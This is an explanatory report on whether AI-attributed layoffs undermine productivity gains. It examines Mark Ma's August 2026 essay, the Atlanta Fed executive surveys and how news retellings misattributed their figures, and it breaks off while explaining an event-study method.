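# AI layoffs and the missing productivity gains: the August 2026 essay by Mark Ma, the Atlanta Fed surveys and the follow-up coverage

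## What was published in August 2026, and where the claims came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a routine business purchase after 2022. By the start of 2026, about seven in ten firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia used it in some form, most often a large language model, a program that writes text on request. Managers hoped these tools would help each worker produce more, and some hoped to need fewer workers. A number of US employers then named AI as a reason for cutting jobs, while most executives still reported that AI had not affected productivity at their own firms. Economists, business scholars and the companies themselves disagree about whether and how those two facts are connected.

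The dispute reached a wide public in August 2026 through an essay by Mark Ma, who teaches business administration at the University of Pittsburgh. Ma wrote it for The Conversation, a website where academics explain their research to general readers. The US business magazine Fortune republished the essay on 22 August, and most people who came across the argument seem to have found it there or in a retelling. Ma took the 90% figure in Fortune's headline from a survey by another group of economists and mentioned it in a single sentence near the top of the essay.

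### A few definitions

Labour productivity means output per worker or per hour worked. The economists behind the 90% figure define it as sales per employee. By that definition, a firm with 100 employees and sales of $20 million a year has a productivity of $200,000. If an AI tool helps the same 100 people sell $21 million, productivity rises by 5%, to $210,000. If the firm instead dismisses ten people and still sells $20 million, productivity rises by 11%, to about $222,000. If the remaining 90 sell only $18 million, productivity stays at $200,000. And if the tool lets everyone go home at three o'clock but sales stay the same, sales per employee do not change.

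In this report, an AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer publicly gives AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. Such an announcement is much better evidence of what the company told the public than of what its software can do.

Ma's team measured how positive executives sound about AI (management tone) using transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly conferences where managers of a listed company discuss its results with investors. The team also measured how positive or negative workers' comments about AI are (employee AI sentiment) using reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers.

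### From the survey to the headline

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms (the "four-country survey"). Teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank), the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked the executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US non-profit that circulates economists' working papers, issued the paper on 16 February 2026, half a year before the essay.

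The paper's best-known number changed between versions. In February, the abstract gave the share of firms reporting no impact on either employment or productivity as "over 80%". That wording appears in an edition that Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), members of the same team, released through the Hoover Institution at Stanford. The abstract of the March revision has "nine-in-ten", and the text gives 89% for labour productivity alone. The Atlanta Fed's own edition, dated 24 March, has the older abstract by Yotzov and colleagues, with "more than 80 percent", so readers who look there for the well-known 90% will find a different figure in the abstract.

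One day later the Atlanta Fed issued another paper on nearly the same subject. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives about AI investment, productivity and jobs. Its authors work at the Atlanta and Richmond Feds and at Duke University. This report calls it "the CFO paper" because many of the executives surveyed are chief financial officers. A revision released on 27 May was based on 734 executives. The two papers are easy to mix up because they have consecutive numbers in the Atlanta Fed's series and Brent Meyer, an economist at the bank, is an author of both. But their findings differ, and the CFO paper found positive productivity gains.

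Ma's essay was online by 12 August, the date on a syndicated copy in the *Conway Daily Sun*, a New Hampshire newspaper. That copy has the original title, *Layoffs tied to AI hurt worker productivity*, under which the essay plainly presents a finding by Ma's own team. Ten days later Fortune ran the same essay as *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, a headline that makes it appear to lead with the survey. Fortune's byline names Ma and The Conversation, and a line at the foot says that the article is a republication.

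Retellings in English and Chinese followed within days; one in Ukrainian had already appeared before Fortune's version. On 26 October, Moore (2026) reported for the technology site TechRadar, in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, that only tech firms were benefiting from AI so far. The March version of the four-country survey has thirteen authors, but the NBER's record later listed seventeen, which suggests a further revision.

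### Who Mark Ma is

Before his work on AI, Ma was known for research on return-to-office mandates, which ended or limited remote work after the Covid-19 pandemic. He had himself rearranged his working hours during the pandemic to look after a young son, according to *Remote Work Revolution* (2024), an article in the University of Pittsburgh business school's magazine. He then studied companies in the Standard and Poor's 500, an index of large US firms, with Yuye Ding, a PhD student. They concluded that the mandates lowered employees' satisfaction and did not improve profits, according to Swaney's summary, *New Study Reports that Forcing Remote Workers Back to the Office Hurts* (2024). They advised employers to let high performers who do well at home keep working there and to bring teams together about once a month, according to a University of Pittsburgh account of the work.

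The paper went online in January 2024 and quickly attracted readers. Jones reported in the university's newspaper that it had been downloaded more than 17,000 times and covered by outlets including the *Washington Post*, NPR and the BBC.

Ma and Ding next built the AI Sentiment Tracker with a larger team. It covers more than 3,200 firms and follows their share of AI talent, hiring, retention and salary premiums, as well as the sentiment of employees and executives. Ma described it in an interview with the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, which the Miami Herald ran on 3 June 2026 as *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. In it he made the core claim of the August essay, that employee sentiment explained firm productivity and management sentiment did not. He also said that the threat to jobs was real and that mass layoffs would probably come within five to ten years.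 Ma objects to how managers introduce AI but does not oppose the technology itself, and he said students should still practise with AI tools because "we cannot delay the AI adoption".

Ma's argument about AI is much like his argument about offices. In both, managers impose something on their staff, satisfaction drops, and the financial benefit never appears. Ma may have found the same pattern twice, but a researcher who has found a pattern once tends to look for it again, so the AI case needs a close look and has to be judged on its tests.

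### What Ma found and what Ma cited

The essay reads as one continuous argument, with the figure taken from another source just before the team's own results. The main claims are listed separately below.

| Claim in the August essay | Who found it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of executives believe AI has not yet raised productivity at their companies | An "Atlanta Federal Reserve study", cited by Ma; the figure matches Yotzov and colleagues | Answers from executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries |
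| Announcements of AI investment and AI-attributed layoffs rise together | Ma's team | Hundreds of announcements by US public companies over five years |
| Share prices on average hardly react to these layoffs | Ma's team | Stock-market returns around the announcements |
| Employee AI sentiment is strongly associated with productivity, and drops after such layoffs | Ma's team | Millions of Glassdoor reviews and companies' financial data |
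| Management tone has no significant relationship to productivity | Ma's team | About 10,000 earnings-call transcripts |

Ma does not give the title of the Atlanta Fed study in the text, but it could be either of two papers. The CFO paper is a poor fit because it reports productivity gains, and Ma cites the study for their absence. The four-country survey fits almost exactly, since 89% of its executives reported no impact on labour productivity, which rounds naturally to Ma's "about 90%". "Atlanta Fed study" is still a loose label for that survey, because only four of the thirteen authors on the March version work at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England holds the copyright, and three of the four countries are outside the United States.

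People most often confuse the first and last rows of the table, because both can be shortened to "executives, AI, no productivity". In the survey, executives answered a direct question about their own firms, and most reported no effect from AI. For the earnings calls, Ma's team scored how cheerfully executives talked about AI and found that firms with more cheerful managers were not more productive. The survey result is about whether AI has had an effect, and the earnings-call result is about whether outsiders can learn anything about a firm's productivity from its managers' enthusiasm, so either could be true without the other.

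Ma describes executives as "consistently optimistic" on the calls, but most executives in a central bank's survey saw no effect. The two sources cover different groups of firms, so the difference doesn't show that the same people contradicted themselves. Still, executives on earnings calls are speaking to shareholders, which is a reason to treat their statements with some care.

### How the retellings blurred the sources

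Some journalists distinguished the Atlanta Fed's findings from Ma's claims. The earliest retelling, InternetUA's *Ілюзія економії. Чому масові звільнення заради ШІ знищують продуктивність компаній* (2026), a Ukrainian article of 17 August whose title begins "The illusion of savings", credits the Atlanta Fed with the 90% figure and Ma with the rest. Tangermann's *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (2026), published on the technology site Futurism on 25 August, was even more careful. Tangermann linked to the survey paper, gave the 89% figure, and told readers that Ma "was not involved in the research". His one error was to credit the survey to researchers at the NBER, which circulated the paper but did not run the survey.

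Two Chinese news sites also left out the survey's British, German and Australian firms. On 26 August IT之家's *九成美企高管称过去三年AI未影响就业，且“完全未影响”生产力* (2026), a summary of Tangermann's article, attributed the answers in its headline to nine in ten executives of American companies. A day later 环球网's *调查：九成美企高管表示过去三年 AI 未影响企业生产力* (2026) again mentioned only American executives in its headline and gave Fortune as its source. By then the figure had passed from the survey team to Ma, then to The Conversation, Fortune and 环球网, and a reader of the last report would reasonably suppose that Fortune had polled American executives.

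Follow-up coverage also misreported Ma's own results. Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that sells AI training and advice, correctly called the Atlanta Fed's work a "parallel study". But its blog post said the essay's conclusions came from an analysis of more than 3,200 firms, a figure that refers to the AI Sentiment Tracker and does not appear in the essay. The post also called employee sentiment "the strongest predictor" of productivity gains from AI, whereas Ma had called it "one of the strongest predictors" of productivity.

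Describing the two sources as one "Atlanta Fed and Pitt study" gets the credit wrong and also makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Such a study would show, in one set of firms, both that the gains are missing and why. The finding that gains are missing comes from a survey of executives in four countries, while the explanation comes from reviews, calls and announcements at US public companies. Using that explanation for the survey's finding assumes that what happens at large listed American firms also happens at the much broader range of firms in the survey. That may be so, but neither group of researchers has shown it.

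### Who disagrees with whom

The economists who ran the surveys think AI adoption is at an early stage and that financial gains mostly lag behind changes in the work. Executives in the four-country survey report little effect so far and expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years. The CFO paper finds gains already, though executives perceive larger gains than the revenue figures show. In a column for general readers, Sparks, Meyer and colleagues describe the use of AI at typical US firms as widespread but shallow.

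Ma thinks employers are undermining the productivity gains themselves. In his view, workers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs to AI, or who fear they are next, resist the tools, so managers do not get the efficiency they paid for. He calls layoffs in the name of AI "self-defeating" and wants companies to spend on training and share the gains with staff.

Ma describes and rejects the companies' argument for cutting jobs. They argue that if AI makes each employee more efficient, a firm needs fewer of them for the same work, and that lower labour costs are the quickest return it can show investors. Some firms in Ma's sample cut jobs to free money for AI they had not yet bought. Investors have sometimes approved of such cuts. Shares in Block, a financial technology company, jumped when it announced that it would cut staff because of AI.

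The difference between the economists and Ma matters in practice to managers. A firm that has already cut jobs can wait for the gains if they are merely late, but if Ma is right, waiting will not help as long as the layoffs go on.

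## What executives told the Atlanta Fed's surveys

The economists who think the gains are merely late have a strong case, starting with how little most people use AI at work. In December 2025 US employees spent an average of about 1.8 hours a week on generative AI, or 4.5% of a forty-hour week, according to a survey of around 3,000 people by Yotzov and colleagues. In the February version of their paper, they cite a review of research that puts the productivity gain from AI in particular settings at 15% to 30%. If AI improves 4.5% of working time by that much, output per worker rises by between 0.7% and 1.4%, and sales rise with it only if the firm uses the saved time to produce something it can sell. Most executives could easily miss an effect of that size, even if morale were good.

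Most firms also spent very little on AI. *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) puts the median firm's AI spending in 2025 at roughly $2,000. Median revenue among the same firms was $46 million. Earlier technologies such as computers took years to show up in productivity statistics, even though companies spent far more on them. On average, executives in both surveys expect larger effects soon.

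To set monetary policy, central banks need to know whether AI's impact on productivity is 10%, 1% or 0.1%, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, in slides for a talk at the San Francisco Fed. They estimate from their survey that the effect so far is between 0.1% and 1%. Executives expect an effect a little above 1% over the next three years.

### Who answered the four-country survey

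Yotzov and colleagues added the same questions about AI to four existing panel surveys of business executives. The Atlanta Fed asked the questions in November 2025 through its Survey of Business Uncertainty, which collects about 1,000 responses a month. The Bank of England asked them between November and January through its Decision Maker Panel. Macquarie University heard from 602 Australian firms in early December, and the Bundesbank from about 2,500 German firms in January.

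Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers: 70% in the US panel, 87% in Australia and more than 90% in the UK. In the US and the UK, recruiters telephone executives to confirm their identities before adding them to the online panel, and participants are unpaid. Paid online surveys of narrow groups attract people who falsely claim to belong to those groups, and Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which as many as 80% of respondents were impostors.

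Estimates of AI use vary widely, probably partly because the surveys have different respondents. A US Census Bureau survey put the share of businesses using AI at 18% in December 2025, while the consultancy McKinsey put it at 88% of organisations that year. The 69% in the four-country survey lies between them, but it is based on a broad definition that includes any firm using at least one technology on a list ranging from text generation to robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 41% of firms use a large language model to generate text.

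To measure productivity, the researchers asked each executive how adopting AI had affected the firm's "volume of sales per employee" over about the previous three years. Executives could choose an increase or decrease of more than 5%, a smaller increase or decrease, or no impact. They then answered the same question about the next three years, and answered both questions for the number of employees. To calculate averages, the researchers counted every change of more than 5% as 7.5% and every smaller one as 2.5%.

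### What the executives reported

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on productivity, past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| No effect on employment, past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| Average effect on productivity, past three years | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% |
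| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% |

The 89% covers all firms, including the three in ten that use no AI and could hardly have felt an effect from it. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, then about 16% of users had noticed a change in productivity and 84% had not. In the US, UK and German panels, the researchers also gave more weight to firms with more employees, so the figure isn't a simple count of executives.

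Australian firms in the table use AI least but report the largest gains so far. The Australian panel itself is a likelier explanation than real differences between the economies. It dates only from 2024, it is the smallest of those with a stated sample, and its results are unweighted. The February version of the paper also implies that the Australian respondents, unlike the others, were paid. American firms use AI most but report no larger gains than German ones.

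The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 28% did not use it in a typical week, 41% used it for up to an hour, and 7% used it for more than five hours. But use was rising fast. In the UK panel, the share who never used AI fell from 45% in early 2025 to 25% by the winter.

Three in five firms expect AI to have no effect on their productivity over the next three years either, so most are more cautious than the average forecast of a 1.4% gain suggests. A quarter expect a small gain and 12% a large one, and these two groups account for the entire average. Spread over three years, the average gain is a little under half a percentage point a year. That would help the many rich countries with weak productivity growth, but it is far less than the transformation AI companies describe.

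The forecast 0.7% fall in employment amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. Most of that reduction may not involve layoffs. The Bank of England asked some of the UK firms that expected cuts how they would make them, and about two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives the two-thirds figure alongside the four-country forecasts, but the figure covers only those UK firms.

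US workers in the December survey, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their own firms by about 0.5% over three years. The paper's abstract compares this with the 0.7% decrease that executives expect across all four countries. The gap is wider in the fairer comparison with American executives, who expect a 1.2% decrease.

### Why "over 80%" became nine in ten

Yotzov and colleagues changed only the abstract between the February and March versions of their paper, so a reader comparing the two abstracts might wrongly think that the share of firms seeing no effect rose. The body of the February version already gives the March figures of 89% for productivity and more than 90% for employment.

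The authors do not explain the change, but the wording offers a plausible reason. In the February abstract, no impact "on either employment or productivity" can mean that a firm felt neither effect. Fewer than 89% of firms would fit that description, unless every firm with an employment effect also had a productivity effect. If 11% of firms reported a productivity effect, just under 10% reported an employment effect, and none reported both, then about 80% would have reported neither. So "over 80%" is a safe statement about the two effects together, while "nine-in-ten" describes each effect separately, which is also how Ma and the headlines used it.

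### Checking the arithmetic

The forecasts for output, employment and productivity should fit together, because output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. For small changes, the percentages roughly add up:

change in output ≈ change in productivity + change in employment

The abstract's rounded figures, an output gain of 0.8% and an employment loss of 0.7%, imply a productivity gain of 1.5%. The researchers report 1.4% because the unrounded figures, 0.76% and −0.68%, give 1.44%.

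This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody asked the executives about output. Yotzov and colleagues calculated the 0.8% output figure by adding the other two, as a note under their summary table explains, so the three figures had to agree. A firm that expects to sell more per employee with fewer employees may well expect higher total sales, but the abstract goes further and lists output among the things executives predict.

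The full paper confirms that the average productivity gain over three years was 0.29%. If the 89% of firms that noticed no effect contributed nothing to that average, the other 11% had an average gain of 0.29 ÷ 0.11, or about 2.6%, which is less than 0.9% a year.

But the 2.6% depends heavily on how the researchers converted the boxes executives ticked into percentages. If all of the 11% had ticked the box for a small gain, which counts as 2.5%, the overall average would have been 0.275%, almost exactly the published figure. If the researchers had counted a small gain as 1% instead, the average would have been about 0.1%. A firm also counts as 7.5% whether AI raised its sales per employee by 6% or doubled them, so the results don't rule out a few firms that AI has transformed.

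### The CFO paper's larger gains

At almost the same time, another group of executives gave a more positive account. The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Richmond and Atlanta Feds, has a standing panel of about 2,500 US financial executives, 602 of whom answered its questions about AI between 11 November and 8 December 2025. Another 132 answers came from Duke alumni, members of the professional association Financial Executives International, and executives at Nasdaq companies. The response rate in the main panel was 24%, or 45% among executives who had answered at least one survey in the previous two years. The median firm had 118 employees.

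These executives reported that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% over the previous 12 months, and they expected a further 3.0% in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated a second measure from the same questionnaire by subtracting the change in employment that each executive attributed to AI from the change in revenue they attributed to it. On this measure, the gain was 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected for 2026.

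A few invented cases show how the reported and implied productivity gains can differ. If a finance chief reports that AI raised revenue by 1% to 5% and left employment unchanged, the researchers count the revenue gain as 3%, so the implied productivity gain is also 3%. If the firm also cut its staff by 1% to 5% because of AI, the implied gain is 6%. If another finance chief reports that output per worker rose by 5% to 10% but that neither revenue nor employment changed, the reported gain is 7.5% and the implied gain is zero, and enough answers like this would produce the gap.

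Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to delay. Staff may work faster and produce better work long before customers pay more for it, and firms spend much of the early period experimenting and learning. As evidence, they note that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match those implied for 2026, on average and in each of four broad sectors. On this reading, the 1.8% gain executives reported for 2025 shows up in revenue a year later.

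The match is only suggestive evidence of a delay, because the 2026 figure is a forecast that the same executives gave in the same questionnaire. Executives who believe AI has already made their staff more productive will probably expect revenue to follow, whether or not it does. The gap could also have other causes. Workers may spend the time they save on tasks that nobody pays for, competition may force companies to pass the benefit to customers as lower prices, or executives may overrate a tool they have bought. The late 2025 survey can't separate these explanations, but revenue data from 2026 could help.

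Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI mainly to develop products or reach customers had larger implied gains than others in their sector. Firms that rated product development as very important had gains 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 and 1.2 points higher in the forecasts for 2026. A strong wish to reduce labour costs was not reliably associated with gains in the main estimates, but it was in the 2026 forecasts when the researchers gave more weight to large employers. These are correlations, and better-run firms may both develop more products and get more out of AI. Still, the typical firm's gains do not seem to come from cutting staff.

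*AI, productivity, and work*, a June 2026 summary by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues for the economics site VoxEU, likens most AI adoption to "renting intangible capital from upstream providers". Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones. In the 1990s, by contrast, companies bought their own computers and software. Renting lets a firm start quickly and cheaply, which helps explain why AI adoption is so widespread but still shallow.

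### The half-million jobs

The same survey produced the most widely quoted forecast of AI job losses for 2026, usually rounded to 502,000. Baslandze and colleagues give the exact figure as 501,836, or less than 0.4% of the workforce, which is consistent with another Atlanta Fed estimate. Economists at the bank estimated total AI spending by private US firms at about $280 billion by multiplying $2,068 per employee by the number of private employees outside farming. That implies roughly 135 million employees, of whom 501,836 are 0.37%.

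The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs. More than half of the expected loss is in high-skill services, such as education, health care and professional services, and finance accounts for another 111,000 jobs. The intervals for manufacturing and construction, and for low-skill services, include zero.

The half-million figure can include posts left empty as well as layoffs, because the researchers asked about AI's effect on total employment. Large firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while firms with fewer than 500 employees expected a tiny increase. When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to describe the roles that AI would replace, half said it would replace none.

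### How both surveys can be right

"Nine in ten saw no impact" and "AI raised productivity by 1.8%" conflict much less than they appear to, because the first is a share and the second is an average. If 90 of 100 firms had no gain and the other ten gained 6% each, the average gain would be 0.6%.

In the CFO data summarized by Baslandze and colleagues, the implied gain for 2025 is zero at the 75th percentile, so at least three-quarters of the firms had no implied gain. The median of the executives' direct answers is also zero. The main paper reports "median" implied gains for 2026 of 1.62% at small firms and 2.41% at large ones, but these must be averages. The appendix gives a median of zero for the whole sample, and its average of 1.8% matches the two figures weighted by the number of small and large firms.

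The questions also differed. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. Executives in the CFO survey rated "output per worker", which many could have taken to mean how much work people get through. The fairest comparison is between the four-country survey and the CFO paper's implied gain, because both are based on sales. This lowers the CFO figure from 1.8% to 0.6%.

American firms in the four-country survey reported an average gain of 0.24% over three years, while the CFO sample reported 0.6% in a single year. The different periods make the remaining gap harder to explain, because that year falls almost entirely within the three, and its gain should also appear in the longer period unless earlier declines offset it. Differences in firm size and sector do not seem to explain the gap either, since Baslandze and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the US economy and still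 got 0.6%.

The answer options explain some of the remaining difference between the two surveys. In the CFO survey an increase of more than 10% counts as 15%, but in the four-country survey no increase can count for more than 7.5%, so a few very high answers raise the CFO average much more. The choice of respondents may matter too, since executives interested in AI were probably more willing to complete a long questionnaire about it. In the March version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues wrote that the findings of the two surveys "generally corroborate" each other. That is fair for the broad pattern of small past effects and larger expected ones, but the size of the past gain clearly depends on how the question is asked.

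### What an executive can know about AI's effect

Both surveys ask executives to estimate AI's effect on productivity, which is difficult because a company's accounts show its sales and number of employees but not what it would have sold without AI. If sales per employee rose by 4% in a year when the firm won a big contract and closed a weak branch, its finance chief has to guess how much of the rise came from AI.

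Yotzov and colleagues defend their respondents by comparing the panels' past forecasts of sales and employment with what happened a year later. The forecasts and outcomes do move together, but the fitted slopes in the charts are only 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment. A firm that forecast growth ten points higher than another's typically ended up only about five points ahead, so "accurate" is a generous description. More importantly, forecasting total sales well does not show that someone can identify the part due to AI.

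The executives' estimates could be too low or too high. An executive who suspects a gain of half a percent may well tick "no impact", and if all of the 89% who chose that answer had such an unreported gain, the average would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%. Workers may also see changes that their managers miss. The US employees surveyed in December thought AI had raised productivity at their firms by 0.49% over three years, twice the figure from American executives. But people tend to think well of purchases they approved, which could inflate executives' estimates. Baslandze and colleagues list optimism, ambiguous questions and noise among the limits of their data.

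These errors matter much less for large effects than for small ones. If AI had raised sales per employee by 10% at most firms, it is unlikely that so many executives would have answered "no impact", especially since they were replying to a central bank and had no shareholders to impress or reassure. The surveys are therefore good evidence that most firms had not seen large gains by the end of 2025, but they can't show whether the average gain was closer to zero or 1%.

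The forecasts deserve more caution than the reports about the past. Executives in the four-country survey expect AI to affect productivity about five times as much over the next three years as it did over the last three. Between early 2025 and the following winter, UK firms changed their forecast of AI's effect on employment over three years from −0.8% to −1.4%. It was reasonable to revise the forecast because AI was improving fast, but a three-year forecast that changes this much in under a year is a weak basis for deciding how many people to employ.

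Neither group of researchers asked about morale or workers' resistance to AI. Their results fit the view that productivity gains are delayed, but they would look the same if Ma were right that employers had prevented them.

### Spending and hiring plans in 2026

Executives know more about what they spend on AI than about what it does for them, because they get invoices for the spending. By May 2026 the answers to the four-country survey were about six months old, and the team was planning an update with help from more central banks. In the meantime, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reported answers to extra questions that the Atlanta Fed asked US firms in March.

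Firms reported spending an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of about 50%. But more than half of the respondents planned to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, the price of a subscription at about $17 a month. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. The economists capped the most extreme answers before calculating the 2026 average, which would otherwise have been $3,108.

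Industries differed almost as much. Professional and business services planned to spend $3,470 per employee, and manufacturers nearly $900. If gains follow spending, they should appear first at the few firms that spend heavily, and a survey that mostly covers other firms will show little gain for some time. The spending figures fit the economists' account well in this respect, but they do not show that the money was well spent.

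The same executives expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next 12 months by 0.8% for workers with a college degree and 1.1% for those without one. In professional and business services, the expected reduction for workers without degrees was 1.8%. Barrero and colleagues think their estimates of AI's effect on employment are probably too gloomy, because executives can't report the jobs that new firms will create or the extra demand that higher productivity would bring.

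## Mark Ma's case that AI layoffs defeat their purpose

The Atlanta Fed's economists asked executives whether AI had raised productivity. Mark Ma set out to explain why it mostly had not, and he blames the way managers handled AI. He argues that a company under pressure to show a return on its AI spending cuts jobs and gives AI as the reason. The remaining workers fear they will be next and turn against the technology, although AI can only make the firm more efficient if they use it every day. Their hostility lowers productivity, offsetting the gains the firm hoped for.

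The story is plausible. An accountant who thinks each task she gives an AI tool brings her closer to being laid off has little reason to give it more. But Ma's team tested the links separately, with different data. His essay gives only round numbers for the data and no figures for the strength of the links, such as a coefficient showing how much productivity changes with a given change in sentiment. It also doesn't list the controls, the other differences between firms that the researchers held constant.

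The technical work behind Ma's essay is probably *Tracking Artificial Intelligence Sentiment in the US Labor Market*, a paper by Yuye Ding, Ma, Jun Wu and Yucheng Yang dated 26 April 2026. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a critical study of how people talk about AI, cites that paper as evidence that layoffs make employees view AI less favorably and discourage them from using it more.

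### Do AI spending and layoffs go together?

Ma's team collected hundreds of company announcements over five years and found that AI investments and AI-attributed layoffs became more frequent at the same time. Ma thinks this is "unlikely to be coincidental" and concludes that companies treat job cuts as part of their AI strategy.

The pattern is weak evidence for that conclusion, because almost everything to do with AI became more common over those five years. The counts of AI investments and layoffs could both have risen after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 even if the companies investing were not the ones cutting staff. A better test would be whether firms that announce an AI investment later announce layoffs more often than similar firms that announce no such investment. The companies that cut staff first to free money for AI clearly did have such a strategy, but AI cannot have made their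 workers redundant before the companies bought it.

Ellison (2026) reported on the news site Forkast that the Ramp Economics Lab and Revelio Labs had followed a broader set of 21,599 US firms. The heaviest spenders, at roughly $30 or more per employee per month on AI tools, increased their headcount by 10.2% in the two years after adopting them. Growing firms may buy more software, so this does not show that AI creates jobs. But it does suggest a bias in a study of announcements, since a company that buys AI tools and keeps hiring has little reason to announce that it is not laying anyone off. Ma's pattern may well hold for large listed companies that want investors to notice both decisions, but it is a poor guide to what the typical buyer of AI does.

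### What Glassdoor reviews can measure

The team searched millions of Glassdoor reviews for comments about AI and found that their tone was much more negative than that of the reviews as a whole. In the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* interview that the Miami Herald carried, Ma said that in almost every case employees were still satisfied with their firm but unhappy with its adoption of AI.

Reviewers complained about poor training, few chances to learn new skills and bad leadership on AI, and some doubted that the tools made anyone more productive. Comments about job security were the most negative by far. Ma's team then found that employees' sentiment about AI fell sharply when companies announced layoffs they attributed to AI. Ma also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, so the worry extends beyond firms that have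 made cuts.

This is the most convincing part of the case, but few reviews mention AI. The AI-Driven Enterprise Institute (AIDE), a research and benchmarking organisation, examined more than 500,000 Glassdoor reviews, according to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers. Only 4,278 discussed AI, according to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026). That is less than 1%, even though AIDE looked only at large US companies between January 2024 and June 2026, when AI was constantly in the news.

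If the same share holds for Ma's data, a million reviews contain about 8,500 comments on AI. The AI Sentiment Tracker, the team's wider project, covers more than 3,200 firms, so that would average fewer than three comments per firm. The essay does not give the number of firms in its own analysis, and "millions" of reviews could mean two million or ten. A big employer will have plenty of comments and many smaller ones will have hardly any, so a firm's sentiment score may depend on a handful of people who felt strongly enough to write. Such scores would be noisy, but random noise in a measure usually weakens its association with anything else, so noise alone is unlikely to have produced a strong association.

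A bigger worry is that the mix of reviewers may change after a layoff. Glassdoor accepts reviews from former employees, and people who have just lost their jobs to AI will probably write bitter ones. The average rating could then fall even if the employees who stayed, on whom Ma's argument depends, had not changed their minds. Researchers can address this by using only reviews from current employees and by comparing each firm with similar firms that made no cuts in the same months. Ma's essay mentions neither check.

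AIDE's results also point to distrust of senior leaders, as distinct from fear of dismissal. Employees who wrote negatively about AI rated their senior leaders 2.04 out of 5 on average, while those who wrote positively rated them 3.34, a wider gap than for pay, culture or work-life balance. The distrust and the fear are hard to separate, but the difference matters for managers. A promise of no layoffs should calm the fear, but it will do little if staff don't believe the person making it.

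### From sentiment to productivity

Ma reports a "strong association" between employees' sentiment about AI and firm productivity. He also says that anti-AI feeling lowers productivity, which an association alone cannot establish. He describes the productivity measure only as based on employers' financial information. It could be sales per employee, or it could be total factor productivity, an estimate of how much a firm produces beyond what would be expected from its workers, buildings and equipment.

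*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) measured productivity by revenue per employee because total factor productivity needs much richer data and stronger assumptions. Firms with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee, which fits the missing productivity gains that Ma wants to explain.

The choice of productivity measure matters here because dismissing staff while keeping the same sales immediately raises sales per employee, however miserable the remaining workers are. Layoffs could therefore lower sentiment and raise measured productivity at the same firm. Ma comes close to conceding this when he says that remote work or factors such as downsizing in the technology sector explain the rise in US productivity since 2021 better than AI does. His essay thus treats job cuts as a possible cause of higher productivity across the economy and a cause of lower productivity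 inside firms. Both claims can be true only if the cuts that companies blame on AI do much more damage than ordinary ones.

Ma reports that sentiment falls after layoffs and that firms with lower sentiment have lower productivity. He does not report a measured link between layoffs and productivity, although the essay's original title describes layoffs as hurting worker productivity.

Even if layoffs go with lower sentiment, and lower sentiment goes with lower productivity, layoffs do not have to go with lower productivity. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relationship) to +1 (exactly together). For example, the correlation between layoffs and sentiment might be −0.30, and the correlation between sentiment and productivity +0.30. If layoffs affect productivity only through sentiment, the correlation between layoffs and productivity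 is −0.30 × 0.30, or −0.09. But layoffs can also affect productivity in other ways, for instance by closing a weak division, and then the correlation could be anywhere from about −1 to +0.82. To find out how AI-attributed layoffs affect productivity, the researchers would have to compare productivity directly before and after them.

Ma's boldest claim is that the damage "offsets any expected productivity increase". Suppose AI would raise a firm's productivity by 2% if nobody resented it, and a layoff lowers employee AI sentiment by half a standard deviation (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a firm from the average). The damage cancels the gain if a full standard deviation of sentiment is worth 4% of productivity. If it is worth 1%, the firm keeps three-quarters of the gain, and Ma's "self-defeating" is the wrong word. The essay gives no coefficient, so readers cannot tell which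 figure is closer to the truth.

### The share-price test

Ma's team also looked at how investors reacted to the layoffs. Economists do this with an event study. They begin by estimating how a company's shares normally move with the market, usually from several months of prices before the announcement:

expected return = α + β × market return

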